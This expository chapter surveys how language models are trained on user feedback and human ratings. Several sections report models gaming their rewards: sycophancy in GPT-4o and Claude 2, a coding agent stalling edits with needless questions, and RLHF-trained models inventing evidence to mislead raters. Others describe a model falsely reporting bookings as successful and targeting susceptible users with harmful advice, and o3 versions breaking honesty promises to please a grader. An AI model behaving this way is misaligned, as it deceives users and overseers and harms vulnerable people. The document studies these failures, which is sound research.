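*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses complaints from users to train a model without needing anyone to supply a good answer. Each training pair consists of a rejected answer, which a user complained about, and a preferred answer, which the model being trained writes after seeing the complaint. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, then writes new preferred answers for the next round.

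This method suits the available data because dissatisfaction is more common than satisfaction. GPT-4 identified dissatisfaction in 12% of about 89,000 WildChat conversations and satisfaction in 5%. After two rounds of training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, and a 14-billion-parameter one improved from 55.1 to 58.3. An earlier method that used the answers users liked as preferred examples made both models worse.

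The users' complaints may not have contributed much to these gains. The method worked almost as well when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint. It also worked on a dataset with no user complaints, where the losers were answers that GPT-4 scored lower. The larger model reached 59.3 with that dataset. The losers from WildChat came from older GPT models, so a recent model may have written better answers even where nobody complained. A control with randomly chosen logged answers as losers would show whether the complaints mattered, just as shuffling the stars at eBay tested whether the ratings mattered.

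A more selective approach is to decide what the model should learn from each complaint. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split a user's message into separate points. For example, a user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy from cooking and request an unrelated poem. The correction should change how the model answers by default, the analogy is an optional refinement that suits some occasions, and the model can learn nothing about its original answer from the request for a poem. In their data from real users, about 19% of the points were required corrections, 43% were optional refinements and 38% gave the model nothing to learn.

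The original model takes the user's correction as input and computes the probability of each next word in the logged answer. A copy then learns to produce the same probabilities without the correction, so it gets a training signal at every word. A second copy learns to check a finished answer and either leave it unchanged or suggest a refinement.

With both copies, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 65.9% to 69.7% on IFEval, a test of whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. A program checks the answers, so the gain can't come from a judge's preference for a certain style. Treating each message as a single lesson gave 67.9%. Without examples of when to leave an answer alone, the score fell to 57.6%, well below the starting point, so a model that learns from complaints evidently also needs to learn when they don't apply.

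Li and colleagues also compared real feedback with feedback from a simulated user. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Feedback met that standard in 97% of simulated tasks but only 50% of real ones, and the gap was nearly as large after they matched the types of task. Simulations with users this helpful, unlike Kongsilp's polite shoppers, will make learning from conversation look easier than it is.

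### Code suggestions that programmers accept or reject

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer can press a key to accept the suggestion or keep typing, and Cursor trains the model on these decisions with the policy gradient. Programmers have good reason to judge each suggestion because the code will go into their own programs. Cursor releases new versions often, so the model learns from reactions to its own recent suggestions rather than from an old log.

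In Cursor's simplified example, which ZenML's *LLMOps database* summarizes, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor wanted the model itself to stop producing unpromising suggestions. A simpler solution would be to block them with a separate filter, as GitHub Copilot did in 2022.

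In September 2025, Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, assuming they did the same amount of work, but were interrupted less often. If they had previously accepted 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept 30 out of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. This helps users, but a model could achieve it by learning when not to make a suggestion, without writing better code.

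Accepted code can also turn out to be wrong later. Cursor tracks what happens after users accept edits from its coding agent, Composer, including whether the edits stay in the code and whether the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes a system that can produce a new version of Composer every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that, in a randomized live test, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied messages fell by 3.13%.

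Composer also learned to avoid bad ratings without doing better work. As daily.dev reports, it sometimes issued broken commands to its tools, and it put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, because users couldn't reject an edit it hadn't made. At Meta, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had created the opposite bias, against asking questions even when the request was unclear.

### What only a live test can show

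A log records what people reacted to and how often, and a model trained on it can screen new versions with little effort before any user sees them. But the log can't show that changing the answers would change what users do. People who enjoy chatting may give more hearts and return more often, so training a chatbot to earn hearts might not bring anyone back. Han and colleagues controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but not for everything that makes someone friendly towards it.

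Randomly assigning users to two versions solves this problem, because the version is then the only systematic difference between the groups. Nie and colleagues ran such a test for seven days on each new version after the public launch, and seven of the eight versions increased use. They also tested individual decisions and found that training on messages sent to the latest version, instead of earlier ones, increased the amount of use by 10.6%. This suggests that logs become less useful for training as the model changes. GitHub also runs live tests on new models for code suggestions, after automatic tests and a trial among its own staff.

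These tests need many prompts when reactions are rare. If one message in a thousand gets a heart, a test needs about 1.6 million prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase. Meta's calculation for the heart experiment used one million.

Nie and colleagues measured average use only among people who had used the product during the test. This kind of average can rise when people leave. If one person sends ten messages a week and another sends two, the average is six. If a new version drives the second person away, the average rises to ten although nobody is chatting more. To guard against this, Nie and colleagues also measured how regularly everyone in the group used the product.

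Neither measure shows whether the answers were true or whether users were better off. A version with an obvious fault can even do better in a live test. Meta's most heavily trained chatbot received 28% more hearts, but it also said goodbye needlessly, which the researchers noticed by reading its conversations.

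## Evidence that models learn to please the rater

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often because users gave more heart reactions to goodbyes. Those reactions accurately reflected what users liked at that moment, so collecting more of them wouldn't have fixed the problem.

### Noise and bias

Random error, or *noise*, averages out over many ratings. A *bias*, which is a consistent tendency to reward something other than quality, does not.

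Suppose someone asks a chat assistant about a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer points out the flaw and another praises the plan. The critical answer deserves 0.3 stars more, but raters add half a star for praise, so the praise averages 0.2 stars more. Individual ratings vary around these averages with a standard deviation of one star. With ten ratings of each answer, the praise gets the higher average about two times in three. With a thousand ratings of each, it practically always does.

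A model trained on human ratings may become *sycophantic*, meaning it agrees with or flatters users even when this makes its answers less accurate or goes against the users' interests.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

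OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and it believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even if the primary reward itself stays the same. OpenAI's account gives no weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, training favours flattery when 0.5w exceeds 0.2(1 − w), which means w is above about 0.29. Combining ratings with other rewards therefore helps only while the other rewards outweigh the ratings' bias.

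OpenAI's automatic tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because users had liked it.

The live test was poorly suited to catching flattery, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automatic and live tests overrule the testers' impressions.

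By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

How much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed is uncertain. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and that the changes may have increased sycophancy only in combination. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so generally. A comparison with a version trained with all the other changes but without the ratings would isolate their effect, but OpenAI describes no such version.

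OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, the company promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let bad behaviour block a release even when live tests look good, and to take hands-on testing more seriously. Neither account includes results from these changes. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for its models, already discouraged sycophancy, but this was not enough without a test of whether the model followed it.

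### Ratings that favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had found this bias in rating data two years earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they analysed 15,000 pairwise preferences that Anthropic had collected to make its assistants more helpful. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal.

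Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can amplify a small bias. If an agreeing answer beats an equally good one 56% of the time, a reward model will learn a reward gap of ln(56/44), or about 0.24. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy then multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^2.4, or about 11.

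Sharma and colleagues also tested how a reward model scored answers to users who stated one of 266 misconceptions. For each misconception, they compared an answer that persuasively agreed with the user to answers that corrected the mistake. The reward model, which Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because another reward model had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

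Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes probably came more from ignorance than from a preference for flattery. A user who believed the misconception might well make more mistakes.

One possible remedy is to ask explicitly for truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues added such a request, and the assistant's agreement to it, to the start of each conversation that the reward model scored. They had a model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic answers to each misconception and used the reward model to select the best. The request reduced sycophancy somewhat, but the reward model still selected sycophantic answers far more often than an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Without the request, the reward model selected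 a sycophantic answer to the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge, which could only choose among the answers it was given.

### The stage of training where sycophancy appears

Biased ratings don't prove that training on them caused the sycophancy. Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes while Anthropic trained it with reinforcement learning, but Sharma and colleagues found that it already did both before this stage. When they used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common.

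In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Some were saved before any training as an assistant, and others after training on example answers or preferences. The versions saved before assistant training rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, while every later version did so at least sometimes. When the user named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

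Some of the later versions had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, so preference training can't be the only source of this behaviour. But the examples may have contained habits that came from ratings. OpenAI, for instance, uses example answers that come partly from existing models.

A model isn't always wrong to change its answer when a user objects, since the user may be right. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for measuring sycophancy in models' answers without studying how people perceive those answers. Finding out whether ratings encourage sycophancy requires showing people flattering answers and asking for ratings.

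### How people rate flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on personal advice between March and August 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. On general requests for advice, 39% of human replies endorsed what the person had done or planned to do, compared with an average of about 87% for the models. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures may not describe current ones.

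The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

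Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. Those who read flattering replies also became more certain that they had been right and less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read critical replies.

Neither version of the study had a neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect dislike of the critical chatbot. In the third experiment, the critical chatbot condemned people's behaviour whatever they had done, so its lower rating may sometimes have been fair. The two experiments with imagined disputes are better evidence of bias, because outside opinion supported the critical reply and participants still preferred the flattering one.

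These results also make OpenAI's plan to measure long-term satisfaction look harder to carry out. People who used the flattering chatbot said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions, so counting returning users could reward flattery too. Asking users weeks later whether the advice had been good might not solve the problem, because someone who never apologised and is now surer of being right may still approve of it.

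Instructing raters to mark down flattery would work only if they noticed it. In the 2025 version, participants called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Warning users that a machine wrote the advice may not help much either. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that the same reply came from a person. The first group rated it lower, but it influenced both groups about equally.

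### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Training can also make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people checked answers that two small language models, each with 7 billion parameters, gave before and after reinforcement learning. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve competition-style problems.

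Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with one of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the public's preferences on a website for comparing chatbots. For programming there weren't enough human judgements, so they simulated a hurried rater. Because students in a trial had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest official tests.

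In the final evaluation, thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check the answer to each question, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer. Training hardly increased how often the models were correct, but people approved of their answers more often.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
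|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, public chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems that both versions got wrong, so the trained model wasn't simply failing on trickier problems. After the model was trained with the first reward, people misjudged its answers, right and wrong, 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

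The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the students' tests found faults in the earlier version's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but not in the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the missed faults.

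Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were correct according to the full answer key or test suite. These models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Most of the problem therefore came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The tasks made it unusually easy to mislead people. The passages averaged about 5,000 word fragments, far more than most people can read in three minutes, and it may have been easier for the small models to produce convincing answers than correct ones. A more capable model could get more of its approval by answering correctly, but its mistakes could also be subtler.

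Wen and colleagues recommend giving raters help, such as AI systems that criticise an answer, write tests or break a task into parts. They didn't try this themselves, and they point out that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

### Different answers for susceptible users

A chat assistant often has information about the user who will rate it, which it would not have about a recruited rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to use that information in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with KTO over several rounds. In each round, another language model played the users and rated the responses thumbs up or thumbs down.

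When all the simulated users were susceptible, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with safety training. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. In another setting, a tool for booking flights always failed, but users couldn't see the error. They disliked hearing about failures, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

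Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. These users had background stories implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave a thumbs up when it encouraged harmful behaviour. The other users rewarded sensible advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise everyone else appropriately. It still learned to target the susceptible users when their stories didn't describe them as gullible.

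This kind of bias is easy to miss. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a developer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect the bias, since the model's scores were about the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but the model remained harmful in the therapy conversations even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve its scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

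The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. Different versions of the filter followed a general instruction, a list of written principles, or a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful.

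The experiments show that a model can find and exploit a small group of users who reward bad advice. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how many real users would reward such advice. Williams and colleagues also call another of their settings unrealistic. In it, users who took a harmful action they had been considering, such as trying a drug, enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly.

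### Following whatever the grader rewards

A model could flatter people out of habit, because flattery earned rewards in training, or it could have learned to work out what its grader rewards and supply that. In the second case, its behaviour should change when it learns something new about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. The grader was an automated program, so the study offers only indirect evidence about human ratings.

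They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't imitate an example. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

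| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and the late version sided with the grader against OpenAI's leaders in both cases. Højmark and colleagues found a similar average trend across 14 sets of tasks involving harmless choices of coding style, although its strength varied between sets. They had first checked the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. In a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

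Ordinary tests can't distinguish a model like this from an honest one, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Penalising bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what the grader penalises. The model's written reasoning doesn't always show what it is doing, either. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report that used a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity. The monitor found signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

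## Studies of the raters: agreement, skill, care and abuse

What a model learns from ratings depends on who gives them, and raters often disagree. To decide how to respond, a developer needs to know whether the raters were careless, lacked the necessary knowledge, understood the question differently or had different tastes.

### How often raters agree

Figures for agreement are hard to compare because some are percentages and others are corrected for chance. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give both for the same labels in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They asked 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, to compare pairs of research reports written by AI systems, with three experts judging each of the 5,651 pairs. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the corrected figure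 is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.428, which matches the kappa they report.

Ties complicate the comparison further. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of images. When two of them each picked a winner, they picked the same one 83.8% of the time, which would give a kappa of about 0.68. Kappa was 0.49 when "tie" was counted as a third answer.

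The table below compares these figures with others. The figures for summaries come from Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020), and the figure for InstructGPT's raters comes from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). For *NegT2IBench* (2026), people checked whether images matched specific statements. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), people judged a chatbot's replies to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. I converted the coefficients marked "about" from percentages, assuming that people who guess pick each option equally often.

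| Task | What raters did | Agreement between two raters | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (2019) | Chose the best of four | 46% | about 0.28 |
| Summaries (2020), researchers | Chose the better of two | 73% | about 0.46 |
| Following instructions | Ranked several answers | 73% | about 0.45 |
| Supportive chat, untrained raters | Looked for specific behaviours | – | 0.08 to 0.29 |
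| Supportive chat, clinically trained raters | Looked for specific behaviours | – | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Images | Chose the better of two | 84% without ties | 0.49 with ties |
| Images | Checked statements | about 90% | 0.72 |
| Research reports, experts | Chose the better of two | 71% | 0.43 |

Agreement also depends on which answers people compare, so the table doesn't rank the tasks by difficulty. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained model, but about 80% when comparing a weaker model's summary with a reference summary. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports on each question, which made it hard for their experts to choose. In *RAVEL* (2026), writing experts who scored nine AI texts for each assignment reached a kappa of 0.71, perhaps because some of the texts were plainly worse than others.

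The 71.4% agreement rate between experts doesn't show how much a model trained on their labels could still improve. Lv and colleagues treat it as a practical upper limit and conclude that their own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But they compare the model with the majority choice of three experts, which is more consistent than one expert's choice. If each expert had an 82.7% chance of choosing the better report in every pair, two experts would agree 71.4% of the time, but a perfect model would match the majority 92% of the time. The limit would be as low as 71.4% only if all experts agreed about some pairs and effectively chose at random on the rest.

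### Why raters disagree

Carelessness is the easiest cause to test for. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) sometimes showed crowd workers an answer that belonged to a different question. The workers rated it below the other answer over 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. They still agreed less about whether the model had made a factual error than about whether it had refused to answer, scoring 0.64 and 0.94 on AC1, an agreement coefficient that stays high when one label dominates. Checking a fact takes more knowledge or effort than spotting a refusal.

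Disagreement can also come from an unclear question. When the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some may have agreed out of politeness, but a rise that large suggests much of the original disagreement came from overlooked details or different ideas of what makes a good summary. More specific questions also help. *NegT2IBench* got a kappa of 0.72 by asking about individual statements, though kappa was lower (0.60) for statements about what an image should not contain. The 2023 survey describes a similar approach for chat assistants, in which raters judge responses against each of several written rules separately.

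Raters' tastes differ even when they are careful and the question is clear. Lv and colleagues' experts agreed more about reports on law (kappa 0.50) and science (0.48) than about those on daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). Frik and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 language models. Different groups ranked the models differently, and the average scores hid what minorities preferred.

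Filtering out this kind of disagreement makes the data less accurate. Suppose 70% of users like short answers and 30% like detailed ones. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of short answers. If the developer drops the raters who often disagree with the majority, everyone left prefers short answers. The gap then grows as large as training allows, and the reward model is wrong about the 30% of users who like detailed answers.

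The image dataset *HPSv3* (2025) used 9 to 19 raters per image and set an agreement threshold of 0.9. This threshold would be sensible for deciding whether a hand has six fingers, but for deciding which landscape is prettier, it would favour images on which people's tastes happen to agree.

Dropping raters who disagree with themselves can also be a mistake, though it seems safer. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored some images again after six months. The two sets of scores agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.54, which counts near misses as partial agreement). The scores changed because the rater had become more critical of errors in how the images represented people, not because the images were ambiguous. A consistency filter might therefore have removed a rater whose judgment had improved.

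### Length, confidence and formatting

Careful raters can agree with each other and still reward the wrong things. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers score 900 answers from 1 to 5 and a different group mark ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less, so training a model on the overall score rewards accuracy only weakly.

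They then instructed models to answer either very confidently or very cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, especially in confident answers. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter, but crowd workers thought they contained more. (The researchers admit that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.)

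Confidence also correlated strongly with the overall score, at 0.68. This may be partly because good answers sound confident. To see whether training on ratings makes models more assertive, Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, with Cohere's Command, trained on preference scores by another method. Llama 2 sounded more assertive at the same level of quality. This is only weak evidence that the training was responsible, because the two models differ in many other ways.

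A rater's judgement of one quality can also affect their judgement of another. Crowd workers marked answers as less factual when they were paired with the wrong question, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the question. Asking raters for separate scores on accuracy, tone and relevance therefore doesn't guarantee separate judgements.

Raters also tend to favour length, as they did with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. In 2024, the Chatbot Arena team, which runs a website where the public votes on pairs of chatbot answers, estimated how style affected votes. Length had a larger effect than headings, bold text and lists. Correcting for style changed the ranking of several well-known models. Such a correction can go too far, because the extra length makes some answers better.

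### Experts and crowd workers

Chi and colleagues' study shows what training adds. Two raters from a professional counselling programme and 94 American adults without that training judged the chatbot's replies for three kinds of behaviour: soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's own version of events. The table gives agreement as kappa or a similar coefficient.

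| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Individual untrained raters | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Average untrained rating against average trained rating | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Averaging about three untrained ratings brought the result much closer to the experts' ratings, but the majority of untrained raters still found only 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts had marked. The sample is small, and even the experts found endorsement hard to judge.

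Untrained raters also gave nearly the same helpfulness scores to replies written in the style of a friend (2.87 out of 4) and of a therapist (2.78). In a larger set of replies, the friend-style ones agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often. Ratings like these could therefore encourage sycophancy, although agreeing with the user isn't always a fault.

Crowd workers may do worse than a language model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 papers with crowd workers and language models, and compared their labels with those of each paper's human coders. Agreement with the original coders (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.20 for crowd workers and 0.33 for language models, both low, and the models came closer in 11 of the 14 papers. An outsider can assign these labels from the text, so the result provides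 little evidence of how well either group can judge whether an answer solved a particular user's problem.

### Raters who hand the work to AI

Some raters will be tempted to use a language model if it can do the job. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46% had used a language model. A follow-up on another platform estimated about 30%, and asking people not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut this roughly in half. The share may be lower for simple ratings, because a chatbot saves less effort when choosing thumbs up or down than when writing text, as these workers were.

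Contractors for chat assistants often have to write as well as rate. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of OpenAI contractors work on real ChatGPT conversations. They read a user's message, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible answers. One aim in their guidelines is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

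A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. The evidence came from internal documents and interviews with three contractors. One admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, and another said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said its contracts forbid this and that it removes anyone it catches.

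The article establishes that this happens and that companies punish it, but does not estimate how many ratings AI produced or show whether they affected ChatGPT. The people who check contractors' work rely on crude clues: repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools as unreliable. Most of these clues are in written comments, so when a rating has no comment, checkers have little to go on except how long it took.

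Having people rate real conversations also creates a privacy problem. According to Cox, OpenAI's contractors don't see usernames, but the messages can contain personal details. Contractors sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person may live. OpenAI filters conversations to remove personal information but acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review.

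Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot. Removing personal details from conversations protects users, but it can make ratings worse, because a rater who can't see that a user has diabetes may prefer a recipe that is bad for that user.

### Checking raters' work

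Quality control usually starts with test questions whose answers the developer already knows. Ziegler and colleagues got their raters through Scale AI, which discarded the work of people who did badly on such questions. When raters judge matters of taste, the test questions need clear-cut answers, because otherwise they test whether raters share the developer's taste. Hosking and colleagues, for example, used responses that answered a different question from the one asked.

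Companies can also screen people before hiring them, as OpenAI did for the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data. Those contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening didn't visibly improve agreement, but it may still have been useful, since OpenAI also wanted people who were sensitive to harmful content.

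Researchers can also check whether raters are consistent by repeating some items without telling them. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) repeated five questions, which can expose someone who answers at random but is too few to measure consistency precisely. A rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of matching on all five (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

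Developers can then collect several ratings of each item. In part of Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This result is better than it looks, because even perfect labels would sometimes disagree with a researcher. If two researchers agree 73% of the time, and each is equally likely to be right, each is right about 84% of the time, so perfect labels would match a researcher's choice only that often.

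A majority vote gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each rater's accuracy without an answer key. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal mark the same large set of answers as good or bad. Ana agrees with Ben 58% of the time and with Cal 58% of the time, while Ben and Cal agree 52% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two raters with accuracies p and q should agree with probability

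pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Assuming that all three do better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for Ana and 60% each for Ben and Cal.

Now suppose Ana marks an answer as good and the other two mark it as bad. A majority vote would call it bad. But the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the answer is good and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is bad. If good and bad answers are equally common, the probability that this one is good is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%.

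When many raters have each seen different items, a program first estimates each rater's accuracy from the majority votes. It then recalculates the labels, giving accurate raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The full method estimates separately how often each rater accepts bad answers and rejects good ones, so it can correct for a rater who is merely generous.

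The method is weak because it assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose Ben and Cal are both still right 60% of the time, but they are fooled by the same confident but wrong answers and so agree with each other 90% of the time. The same calculation now estimates their accuracy at 95% and Ana's at 59%, so the best rater looks like the worst. This could happen if two raters paste every question into the same chatbot. It could also happen if a majority of raters share the same taste, because the method assumes that each item has one right answer.

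### How products ask for ratings

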